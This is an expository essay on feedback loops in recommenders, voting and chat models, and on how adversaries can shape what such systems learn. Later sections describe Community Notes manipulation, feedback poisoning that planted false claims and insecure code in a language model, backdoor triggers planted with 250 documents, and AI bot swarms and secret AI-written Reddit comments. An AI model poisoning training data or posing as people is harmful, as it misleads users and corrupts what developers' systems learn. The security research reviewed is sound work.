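Even a feedback loop that adds no skew on average can make an early, accidental skew last. Imagine a new forum with one direct reply and one gentle one, where each newcomer copies the style of an earlier reply chosen at random. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. Over many such forums, the average share of direct replies stays at 50 per cent, but any one forum is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. Chance has less effect when a forum starts with more replies to copy. If it starts with 84 direct replies and 16 gentle ones, the share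 of direct replies typically settles within about 4 points of 84 per cent.

### Popularity bias in simulated recommenders

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour already popular items more than users' tastes warrant. Chen and colleagues describe several contributing causes. People mostly look at the top of a list and may trust whatever they find there. They also adjust their ratings to match other people's. Users can't click on a post they haven't seen, so a system that treats a missing click as dislike will keep the post hidden.

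Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users who each chose one item per round, with ten new items arriving every time. A user chose the item with the highest value of

known value to the user × rank^(−0.8)

where rank is the item's position in the list. An item in tenth place had to be worth more than six times as much as the top item to be chosen over it. The users already knew about 98 per cent of each item's value to them, so the recommender influenced them almost entirely through the order of the list.

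The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that knew every user's tastes. To measure how alike users' choices became, they paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Recommenders trained only once made users' choices slightly more alike than the ideal one did, but this effect faded. When the recommenders retrained every round, all except the random one made users' choices more alike than the ideal one did, and the excess grew without a matching gain in value to the users.

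Users who got the least value, compared with what ideal recommendations would have given them, tended to be the ones whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that a system which summarises tastes with a few numbers may represent unusual tastes poorly. This is a correlation within a simulation, but the simulated users' tastes never change, so it illustrates how a feedback loop can make people behave more alike without changing what they like.

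*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) started from MovieLens 1M, a collection of about a million real film ratings. Women made up 28 per cent of its 6,040 users, close to group B's share of the forum's members, and supplied 25 per cent of the ratings. In each of 20 rounds, a recommender suggested films, simulated users accepted some, and the program added these to their profiles and retrained the recommender. The researchers tried three algorithms. One recommended the most popular films, one relied on users with similar ratings, and one learned hidden factors behind people's choices.

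With all three, the recommended films became more popular on average over the rounds, and men's and women's recorded genre preferences converged. Women's profiles moved towards the initial average for all users, which men's ratings dominated, while men's moved slightly away from it. Women's profiles also drifted further from where they had started than men's did.

Mansoury and colleagues explain the growth with a formula. If the data contain D ratings of films with average popularity P, and users accept K recommended films whose average popularity is higher by θ, then

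new average popularity = P + K × θ / (D + K)

If 9,000 ratings have an average popularity of 100 and 1,000 accepted films averaging 150 are added, the new average is 105. The old ratings slow the loop, so a developer who trains only on the latest month loses that protection. Under the formula, average popularity grows only while θ is positive, and the formula doesn't prove that θ stays positive.

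The simulation probably exaggerates how easily real profiles drift. Its users accepted films according to their place in the list, so a woman who hated westerns was as likely to accept a western in first place as any other film in that position. Mansoury and colleagues note that they measured change in recorded preferences, not in what people actually like. Some of the difference between women and men may also arise because women had smaller profiles, averaging 144 ratings compared with 174 for men, and adding the same number of films changes a smaller profile more.

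### One random vote

Votes form a faster loop, because members see a score, or a ranking based on it, before they add to it. Good comments also attract votes, so a high score alone doesn't show that earlier votes caused later ones. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) separated the effect of earlier votes from that of comment quality by assigning votes at random on a news site they could not name. According to MIT News, the experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments. Some received an artificial upvote, some received an artificial downvote, and the rest received neither.

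An artificial upvote made the next person to see a comment 32 per cent more likely to upvote it, and raised the comment's final score by 25 per cent on average. An artificial downvote attracted further downvotes, but also extra upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting it. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that these reactions cancelled out in the final scores. The artificial votes also led more people to vote. Taylor and his co-authors found little evidence that these extra voters were a different kind of person, and they conclude that at least part of the effect came from changed opinions.

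Upvotes raised later scores in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics, IT, general news or fun. Duncan Watts, who has studied social influence in similar experiments, asked whether users would correct downvotes as readily on a site where people were less positive.

Experiments on Reddit gave a different result for downvotes. Between September 2013 and January 2014, Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, used a program to cast random votes on new posts and comments and record their scores four days later. They subtracted the artificial vote before comparing the scores.

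| Experiment | Final score after an upvote | Final score after a downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed site | +25% | No significant change |
| Reddit posts | +11% | −5% |
| Reddit comments | No significant change in the average | −37% |

The two sites ordered comments differently. The unnamed site listed them by time, so a downvoted comment stayed where it was and others could correct its score. On Reddit, a downvote can push a comment below its rivals, or out of the 200 that a long thread displays by default, so fewer people see it and can correct its score. Glenski and Weninger favour an explanation based on visibility, but they could not test it because they did not record each comment's position in its thread.

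The figure for Reddit comments is also less reliable than the others. The program was equally likely to upvote a comment, downvote it or leave it alone, yet the final data contain 35,704 upvoted comments, 31,830 downvoted ones and 28,952 controls. Chance would almost never produce such unequal groups. The paper also gives two totals, 128,316 and 96,486, so some comments may have dropped out after the voting. If dropping out depended on the vote, the groups are no longer comparable. The results for posts are more trustworthy because the three groups are nearly equal in size.

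Most posts gained or lost very little. In an earlier report on the same posts, Glenski and colleagues found that an upvote left the median score at 2, while a downvote lowered it to 1. The upvote had a larger effect on high scores, raising the chance of reaching 2,000 by about 25 per cent. Downvotes did not change that chance. Delaying the vote by up to an hour hardly weakened its effect on posts.

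A system that learns from scores also learns from these accidents. In Stanford's collection of Reddit preferences, a comment can count as preferred because its score is one point higher than another's. Such errors should mostly average out over many pairs, unless early voters share a taste. If most of the people who read new posts on the weight-loss forum belong to group A, their early votes will repeatedly give direct replies an advantage that later readers increase.

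### What members learn from likes

Likes can also change what people write next. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) studied 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million tweets. People whose expressions of outrage received more likes and shares were more likely to express outrage later. A political scandal could produce both more outrage and more likes for it, so the researchers also ran two experiments, with 240 participants in total. These supported the conclusion that likes and shares encourage later outrage.

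They describe the pattern as reinforcement learning, in which people repeat what has been rewarded. A standard formula for this is

new expectation = old expectation + α × (reward received − old expectation)

where α sets how quickly someone learns. Suppose a member of B expects 5 likes for either kind of reply, and α is 0.2. Her next gentle reply gets 1 like and her next direct one gets 9. She now expects 4.2 likes for a gentle reply and 5.8 for a direct one. If she wants likes, she has a reason to be blunter, although she may still believe that newcomers deserve gentleness.

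Rewards may also affect how often people post. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* fitted models of reward learning to four large online datasets, and an experiment confirmed that changing the rate of rewards changed how long people waited before posting. If B's members get fewer likes because the feed hides their replies, they may post less often, which lowers B's share of the signal even if none of them changes style.

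According to the British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*, likes and shares had a stronger influence on people in politically moderate networks. People also tend to express more outrage when those around them do. Outrage may therefore grow more easily in a moderate forum than in one where anger is already normal.

Members can misjudge the norm even without being rewarded. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) found in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* that people overestimate how outraged the writers of posts are. In their experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led people to overestimate the group's outrage too, and to think hostile communication was more normal than it was. The tendency was stronger among people who spent more time learning about politics on social media. Lee and colleagues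 found no such link with time spent on Reddit.

### Loops between chat models and their users

A recommender can show each member a different list, but a chat model trained on everyone's preferences may push all its users in the same direction. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that such models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with authority, and then learn from the people they have influenced. The result would be lock-in, where one set of beliefs becomes dominant and hard to dislodge.

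In the mathematical model, one chat model and N − 1 users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Everyone makes a noisy measurement in each round. The chat model combines the users' stated beliefs, giving each a weight of λ₁, and each user then adds the chat model's belief to their own evidence with a weight of λ₂. Nobody subtracts their own earlier contribution, so users treat their own opinion, repeated by the chat model, as independent support.

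Each time confidence is echoed from the chat model to the users and back, it is multiplied by (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂. If this product is above 1, confidence grows faster than the evidence, and the group settles on a false value. With 100 users, the product is exactly at this threshold when the weights λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.1. In simulations, the group found the truth when the product was 0.9 but settled on a wrong value every time when it was 1.1.

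Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but whether it is weak depends on how λ₁ changes with the size of the group. If a chat model averages its users' views, each view gets a weight of λ₁ = 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means each user must trust the chat model more than their own judgement. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

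"False" also covers any departure from the exact answer, however small. If 1,000 people make independent errors, the average of even their first measurements will usually be close to the truth, and a group that locks in to that average may be overconfident but nearly right. The danger is greater when people share the same error. If most members of A wrongly believe that the others expect bluntness, such a loop could make the whole forum certain of it.

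Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 artificial users, all played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. Each user held an opinion taken from a Reddit debate, consulted a supposed expert and updated its view. The same model played the expert, summarising the users' opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. In a debate about whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier, the average moved from about 0.5 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some convergence is unsurprising, because the users all received the same message from a source they had been told to trust, and they received no new evidence. The move to an extreme is more interesting, though it may reflect how this model summarises opinions.

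The researchers also analysed real users' conversations, using 837,989 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a dataset collected over a year through a website offering access to the chatbot. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over time, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. They then checked whether the trend changed suddenly when a new version replaced an old one, and found that it turned downward at all three dates they could test.

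A further analysis followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for who they were, the passage of time and other factors. In all six versions, updates were associated with less variety, but the result was statistically significant in only two, and not in the one using the main measure (p = 0.07). Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. Their measure tracks the variety of subjects people raise with a chatbot, which can fall without anyone changing their opinions, for example if someone asks only about abortion for a month.

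### Experiments that changed people's feeds

If feeds strongly shaped people's attitudes, changing a person's feed should measurably change their attitudes. Researchers working with Meta tested this during the 2020 American election. Andrew Guess and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political polarisation and knowledge did not change significantly. In a companion experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party.

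Two later experiments on X did find effects. In a study published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's feeds for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel warmer towards the other party, and seeing more made them feel colder, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The intervention targeted one kind of post, while switching to chronological order changes many things at once, some of which may offset one another.

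In the other experiment, reported in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions on some political questions, but their party loyalty and their feelings about the other side did not shift. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers suggest this is because of a loop in which the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following them after returning to the chronological feed.

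This could partly explain the null results from 2020, because most Facebook and Instagram users had spent years with ranked feeds before the experiment began. Turning the ranking off for three months did not undo the choices they had already made about whom to follow. But the platforms, periods and political circumstances also differed, and Qiu and colleagues note that reviews of research on echo chambers have reached no definite conclusion.

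The experiments also measured different parts of the loop.

| Experiment | What changed | What did not change measurably |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feeds, Facebook and Instagram | Time spent, posts seen | Polarisation, political knowledge |
| Fewer like-minded sources, Facebook | Sources seen | Eight political attitudes |
| Hostile posts moved up or down, X | Feelings towards the other party | – |
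| Algorithmic feed switched on, X | Engagement, accounts followed, some policy views | Party loyalty, feelings towards the other party |

Stable attitudes are evidence against a feed being able to quickly change people's political beliefs, but a loop could still form in the acceptance signal because that signal consists of behaviour. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users' behaviour became more alike while their tastes stayed the same. Similarly, a member of group B can write blunter replies to get likes without her survey answers changing.

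All four experiments also randomised individual users and left the rest of the platform as it was. Someone with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends who had learned which posts the ranking promoted. The experiments therefore measured the effect of changing one person's feed, which may differ from the effect of changing everyone's.

The weight-loss forum could test for a feedback loop by keeping its bot out of a randomly chosen half of its threads and comparing members' replies in the two halves. A higher share of direct replies in the threads with the bot would suggest that members copy it. The comparison would probably understate the effect, because members who pick up the bot's direct style in one thread can use it in another.

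Chen and colleagues describe a more general remedy, in which the system shows some users randomly chosen items and trains on their responses. This reveals what people think of posts the ranking would have hidden, but those users get a worse feed while they provide the data. In a support group, some members in distress would see random threads instead of the ones most likely to help them.

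## How an adversary can shape the inferred norm

A feedback loop enlarges any initial skew, including one created on purpose. In Glenski and Weninger's experiment, one artificial vote was enough to shift a Reddit post's final score on average. An adversary can choose what to vote for, rather than voting at random as their program did.

### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation requires deceit as well as an intent to influence the system. The manipulator gives the system false information about who judged, how many people judged or what they thought, to change what it learns. A member who upvotes a gentle reply in the hope of seeing more like it also intends to influence the system, but isn't manipulating it because the vote is honest. One way to check for deceit is to ask whether a developer who knew how the votes were produced would still count them in the same way. For example, no developer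 would knowingly count one person with 500 fake accounts as 500 people.

An open campaign by real members passes this check. Suppose only 100 of the 300 members of group B usually vote, so 87.5 per cent of votes favour direct replies. B's members then publish an appeal, and all 300 vote. They want to change what the forum's bot learns, but each casts one vote for the reply they honestly prefer. The campaign lowers the share of votes for direct replies to 70 per cent, which matches what members endorse. A similar campaign by group A alone could make the signal less accurate, but that would be exclusion, not manipulation. It would become manipulation if the campaigners voted down replies they considered acceptable, or hid an agreement to vote as a bloc so that their votes looked independent.

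Moderators who remove their opponents' posts are harder to judge, because removing posts is part of their job. If they announce that the forum no longer accepts gentle replies, they exclude group B, but anyone who trains a system on the archive can find out about the rule and allow for it. If they instead delete 200 of 300 gentle replies and log them as spam, the archive contains 700 direct replies and 100 gentle ones and looks close to unanimous. This is manipulation if they did it to influence the bot, but that would be difficult to prove because the moderators also keep the log.

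People can also be paid to post what they sincerely believe. A company selling a gentle coaching programme might pay 20 members of B to reply every day. Together they would write 600 replies a month instead of about 10, raising B's monthly total from 150 to 740, above A's 700. A developer who knew about the payments would probably count each of these 20 people once, so hiding the payments is deceitful. If the company only wants customers and has never heard of the bot, it does not intend to manipulate the bot, but the bot still learns the same thing.

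Outsiders rarely know about such intentions. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that malicious coordination is hard to distinguish from genuine grassroots activity, which also tends to come in bursts. They add that people may try to discredit real users by falsely accusing them of being bots. Rumours about bots can also be wrong. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* examined viral claims that strikes on data centres had silenced Russian bots, and found no notable decline in activity.

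### Fake profiles and Tay

An adversary may want to promote an item, suppress one, or change what the system learns more generally. According to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), researchers in the 2000s showed that attackers could do similar things to recommender systems, using fake user profiles to push an item up, push it down or damage the recommendations as a whole.

Items with few ratings are the easiest targets because each fake rating changes their average more. If a book has 10 ratings that average 3 stars, five fake five-star ratings raise its average to 3.7. If it has 1,000 ratings, the same five raise it only to 3.01. Many recommenders also compare users with one another, so a fake profile that resembles a real user's history can influence that user's recommendations, even if it has little effect on the overall average.

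Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case of an attack on a system meant to learn from its users. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016, saying it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within a day, users had got Tay to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, a Microsoft research executive, blamed a coordinated attack by a small group who had exploited a vulnerability.

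Some of the worst messages from Microsoft's chatbot Tay merely repeated what users had told it to say, which a chatbot can do without learning anything. People often cite Tay as a model that learned hatred from the public, but Microsoft did not distinguish repetition from learning in its public explanation. Tay is therefore good evidence that people will attack such a system, but much weaker evidence that they changed the norms it had learned.

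### Requiring agreement from people who usually disagree

If a system adds up votes, an adversary with enough accounts can control the result. A bridging algorithm instead rewards support from people who usually disagree. X uses one in Community Notes, its system for adding context to misleading posts. Users write short notes, other users rate them, and the algorithm determines which notes everyone can see. A forum could use the same kind of rule to choose which replies its bot should learn from.

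The algorithm records a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It models each rating as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

where μ is the average tendency of all raters to find notes helpful, and i_u is how much more lenient than average a particular rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u, a single number that can be positive or negative, and f_n is the note's viewpoint. When the two have the same sign, their product is positive and the model expects a higher rating. What remains is i_n, the note's estimated helpfulness to people of any viewpoint.

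A program estimates all these numbers together by minimising

Σ [ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²) ]

summed over all ratings. Notes and raters receive viewpoints solely from the pattern of ratings, so nobody has to declare a political position. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint. It is therefore usually cheaper to explain one-sided support by a shared viewpoint than by a helpful note. According to Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, the basic condition for publishing a note is that i_n exceeds 0.4 and f_n lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

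In this invented example, the raters have viewpoints of 0.5 or −0.5, and each would give a neutral note a rating of 0.3 on average. With these values fixed, the formula gives the following results.

| Who rates the note | Helpfulness (i_n) | Viewpoint (f_n) | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side only, all "helpful" | 0.29 | 0.73 | No |
| Both sides equally, all "helpful" | 0.61 | 0 | Yes |
| Both sides equally, one "helpful" and the other "not helpful" | 0.17 | 0.89 | No |

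The first row is the same for a bloc of 10 raters and a bloc of 10,000, because each additional rating adds a penalty in this version of the formula. X's production code scales the penalties differently, so a larger bloc gains a little, but in this example it could never raise i_n above 0.31. This protection is weaker against raters closer to the middle.

The third row shows that requiring a note to have support from both sides also lets either side block it by withholding support. Suppressing notes may therefore be easier for an adversary than promoting them.

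### Suppressing notes in simulation

Truong and colleagues tested suppression by running X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings. Their main datasets contained 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. Nobody knows the true helpfulness of real notes, but the researchers set it for every simulated note, so they could count how many helpful notes the algorithm failed to publish.

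They then turned some of the raters into "bad raters", who gave low ratings to notes they recognised as helpful. In one version, these raters targeted only helpful notes with a particular viewpoint. When bad raters made up about 20 per cent of all raters, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes on the targeted side, but published notes on the other side about as often as before.

Bad raters had to make up between 5 and 19 per cent of raters to suppress 90 per cent of the targeted helpful notes, depending on how everyone else behaved. Fewer were needed when the other raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, whether their own or the opposing one. The lowest figures therefore apply to divided communities, where a bridging algorithm would be most useful.

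Bad raters did not have to coordinate. The algorithm broke down once about 12 per cent of raters gave low ratings to every helpful note, regardless of viewpoint. It filters out people whose ratings match the final decisions less than two thirds of the time. The filter worked while bad raters were few, but beyond about 12 per cent they changed the final decisions, so their ratings no longer looked unusual.

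The algorithm made many mistakes even without an attack. In the most favourable of the realistic simulations, it failed to publish about 30 to 40 per cent of helpful notes, compared with only 1.3 per cent in a smaller test where every rater rated every note. So much of the failure to publish helpful notes comes from having few ratings per note, and bad raters make it worse.

The simulated attack is crude in ways that could make it look easier or harder than a real one. The bad raters always recognised which notes were truly helpful, which real people cannot do. But the researchers picked these raters at random from the existing ones and had them rate randomly assigned notes, whereas a real group could concentrate on the notes it cared about. Silencing one side across the whole platform would take far more people. The X dataset behind the simulation contained about 1.15 million raters, so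 if the same 5 per cent share applied at that scale, an attack would need nearly 58,000 accounts.

### Promoting notes in real data

Selvam and colleagues studied promotion using X's public data from January 2025, which contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. The attack they examined works because an account's viewpoint depends only on its past ratings. One person can therefore control accounts that appear to hold opposing views, and support from all of them looks like agreement across a divide. Selvam and colleagues call this synthetic consensus.

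Their main measure is the number of extra ratings needed to lift a note's helpfulness score above 0.4. They calculated it for notes less than two weeks old, because X fixes a note's status after that. The table shows the share of notes that fewer than ten extra ratings could lift above the threshold. The narrower range of viewpoints covers those the researchers' simulated accounts had reached, and the wider range adds more extreme positions found among real users.

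| Notes with a starting score | Narrower range | Wider range |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 ("not helpful") | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all unpublished scores) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper emphasises a figure of 10.7 per cent, which applies to the lower-scoring half of notes and the wider range. For the accounts the researchers actually simulated, the figure is 7 per cent. None of the notes the algorithm classed as unhelpful could be promoted so easily. A note that scores below the median is not necessarily false, since many notes lack enough agreement.

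These calculations cover only the core formula, not the full system X uses. The full system also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters. The researchers also assumed that nobody else would react, but publishing a bad note usually attracts more ratings, which may lead to its removal. However, they approximated the smallest number of ratings needed, so an attacker might sometimes need fewer.

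They estimated that manipulating one vulnerable note through the core formula alone would cost about $30, mostly for maintaining the accounts. X has since deployed an additional safeguard that they developed. It recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X requested from contributors, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. An attacker then needs many more accounts, because X asks only some of them for ratings. If X sampled 1 per cent of contributors, the estimated cost would rise a hundredfold.

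Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and another interned there. This gave them the means to fix the problem and an interest in showing that the fix works. The paper does not report an independent test of the complete system with the new safeguard.

In both studies, a handful of ratings can decide whether people see a note. One attack needed fewer than ten ratings. The simulated attack needed 5 to 20 per cent of all raters, but notes in the simulation received 92 ratings on average, so these bad raters would supply only about 5 to 18 ratings per note. The simulated attack needs more raters overall because its aim is to suppress thousands of notes at once.

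### Poisoned feedback for language models

An adversary may be able to influence a chatbot more directly if it learns from its users' ratings. The GPT-4o update showed that ordinary ratings can contribute to an unwanted change in a widely used model, although it was not an attack. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, tested whether one user could cause such a change deliberately.

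The simulated attacker could write prompts and rate the answers but could not edit the answers or the training data. The prompts sometimes made the model give a false or harmful answer, which the attacker rated up. The researchers then retrained the model on a mix of these ratings and ordinary feedback. In the main tests, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned, meaning the attacker had created them to change the model's behaviour.

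The researchers trained two small open models, each with 7 billion parameters, and report the main results for one, Zephyr-7B-beta. The targets included a false claim that an invented animal exists, false financial news, and computer code that omits a standard security check.

| Target | Chosen in multiple-choice tests | Produced in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 65%, up from 5% | Little or no effect |
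| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The 65 per cent comes from the more effective of two versions of the attack, and the other reached 51 per cent. In open-ended answers about the animal or the news, the model generally answered as it would have before the attack, even when trained on datasets of up to 5,000 examples with as many as 40 per cent poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the attacker's answer 16 per cent of the time. The 65 per cent figure measures how often the model chose a false statement from a list, so it is much weaker evidence of a changed belief than it might seem.

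Hillel and colleagues suggest that an attack succeeds more easily when it strengthens an ability the model already has than when it has to replace existing knowledge. If so, norms may be easier targets than facts, because a model that can already write both blunt and gentle replies does not need new knowledge to prefer one. The study did not test this, so the insecure code is only a rough analogy.

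The training method also made a large difference. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from individual upvotes and downvotes. With DPO, the paper reports 11 per cent for multiple-choice tests, though it is unclear whether this is the final rate or the increase, and 5 per cent for open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues describe these effects as comparable to those under KTO, but 11 per cent is far below KTO's 65 per cent.

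The attack hardly affected the models' scores on a general knowledge test, so a company that checked only general ability could miss it. But a commercial developer might filter out suspicious feedback and would normally have far more ratings from other users. The researchers acknowledge that they could not evaluate such safeguards. They had informed major providers of the vulnerability.

### When the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share

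More honest feedback does not necessarily dilute an attack. In the test with false financial news, 100 poisoned examples still led the model to choose the false answer 73 per cent of the time after the researchers added 10,000 ordinary examples. The poisoned examples all push the model towards the same answer, while most ordinary examples concern unrelated questions and do not counteract this.

A simplified formula shows the difference:

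final log-odds = starting log-odds + n × δ − m × ε

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the attacker's answer. Each of the n poisoned examples raises the log-odds by δ, and each of the m honest examples about the same question lowers them by ε. Honest examples about other questions do not appear in the formula. Increasing the probability of the attacker's answer from 5 to 65 per cent raises the log-odds by about 3.6, so 200 poisoned examples would have to contribute about 0.018 each if there were no honest examples about the same question. Real training is less regular than this, but even a thousand honest examples about an unrelated topic, such as cake recipes, are unlikely to correct a false claim about the stock market.

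In the invented forum, members discuss setbacks all the time, so anyone trying to change how the bot answers posts about them has to compete with hundreds of honest replies. The effect depends on what share of the replies are fake. But questions about a newly approved drug may have come up only three times, so a few fake replies could easily outnumber the honest ones.

The same applies to DGRO, which compares a candidate reply with accepted replies from the 150 nearest contexts. If the fake replies are among them, it hardly matters whether the rest of the archive contains 10,000 posts or 9 million. Uniform wording could give the fake replies extra weight, as it can give extra weight to replies from a genuine minority.

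In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in the first stage of training, when a model learns from large collections of text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. Attacks with 250 such documents succeeded at every size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. No attack with 100 documents succeeded. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

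However, a hidden response to a rare phrase is especially easy for an attacker to plant, because no honest document contains the phrase. An attacker trying to influence a forum's everyday norms has to compete with honest examples. Souly and colleagues also found that the attack depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples when they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, but they did not study users' votes. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

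*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites PoisonBench, a benchmark on which the effect of poisoned preference data grew log-linearly with its share of the dataset, meaning that each doubling of the share added roughly the same amount to the effect. This does not necessarily contradict the other results, because doubling the share of poisoned examples in a dataset of fixed size also doubles their number. Only experiments that vary the amount of clean data can separate the effect of share from the effect of number.

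Attackers also face uncertainty. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that changing a preference label affects the trained model less directly and less predictably than changing a numerical reward. For example, an attacker trying to make a bot slightly gentler could make it vague instead.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

All of these experiments used simulations or models under the researchers' own control, so they show that a system is vulnerable, but not that anyone has attacked one this way. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which examines poisoned preferences for image generators, is unusually explicit about this. It describes an adversary's access to the people who label the data as "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact".

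To show that someone had manipulated a learned norm, an investigator would need evidence that someone sent a deliberately false signal, that a system learned from it, and that the system's behaviour changed as a result. Documented campaigns usually provide evidence of the first and sometimes partial evidence of the second.

Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026), written by one of the researchers involved, describes a network of more than a thousand bots that promoted cryptocurrency scams on X in 2023. The bots shared posts and used ChatGPT to hold realistic conversations with one another and with real people. The researcher says this fake engagement caused X's recommendation algorithm to show their posts more widely. If so, the operators succeeded in promoting their own content, but this does not establish that they changed how the algorithm judged anyone else's.

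The team found the bots because the bots' operators had not removed some messages in which ChatGPT refused a request and identified itself as an AI. The team's bot detector could not distinguish these accounts from human ones. More careful operators might have left no such evidence, so the number of known campaigns is weak evidence of how many exist.

A later case involved the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025) reports that University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments there from November 2024 to March 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.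 The researchers told the moderators only after collecting their data (The Decoder, *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*).

The AI wrote 1,783 comments in total, The Decoder reports. The moderators published a list of the accounts, all of them now suspended, and alerted the forum's 3.8 million users. Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that Reddit called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment".

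The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify the study. They said they had checked every comment for harmful content and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the experiment impossible. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but considered the risks minimal. The moderators objected that the team had manipulated members without asking. After the protests, the team decided not to publish its results.

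The researchers deceived forum members, but they did not manipulate a learned norm as defined here, because they wanted to study how people respond to arguments. Their comments still left false evidence in the forum. Retraction Watch notes that OpenAI has an agreement to train models on Reddit content and had used posts from r/changemyview to test how persuasive its models were. A system trained on a copy of the forum from early 2025 could treat a well-received comment by the invented trauma counsellor as evidence of what members accept. It is not known whether any model learned from these comments.

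In August 2026, X said it had found a network of 200,000 suspected inauthentic Chinese accounts. According to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*, 200 of them had posted that AI data centres raise household electricity bills and strain local power grids. OpenAI had reported in June that users probably based in China were using ChatGPT to produce similar material.

Some of the posts shared genuine news stories, and TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* describes the campaign as amplifying legitimate concerns. The campaign is therefore a useful test of the definition. If X is right, the accounts misrepresented how many people held these concerns, even where the concerns were justified. But X did not publish a full list of the accounts or say what the other 199,800 posted. Nothing it released shows that the campaign changed public opinion or what any recommender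 learned.

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, is the best candidate for an attempt to change what models learn. Schroeder and colleagues say that it copies articles across hundreds of domains, has poorly designed pages and attracts few human readers. They infer that it is mainly meant for the programs that collect training text for language models. This is plausible, but an unsuccessful propaganda campaign could also have low traffic and poor design. Their description does not establish how much of the material entered any model's training data or changed its answers.

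### Fabricating a consensus with AI accounts

Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to make such campaigns more effective. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and memories, work towards a common goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. A swarm also needs little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

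Older botnets often posted the same message at the same time, which made them easier to find. A swarm of accounts could produce different arguments in different styles and spread them over several months. A system that learns from acceptance would treat these posts as evidence that many people had independently reached the same view. The accounts could also upvote and reply to one another's posts, adding to the false evidence.

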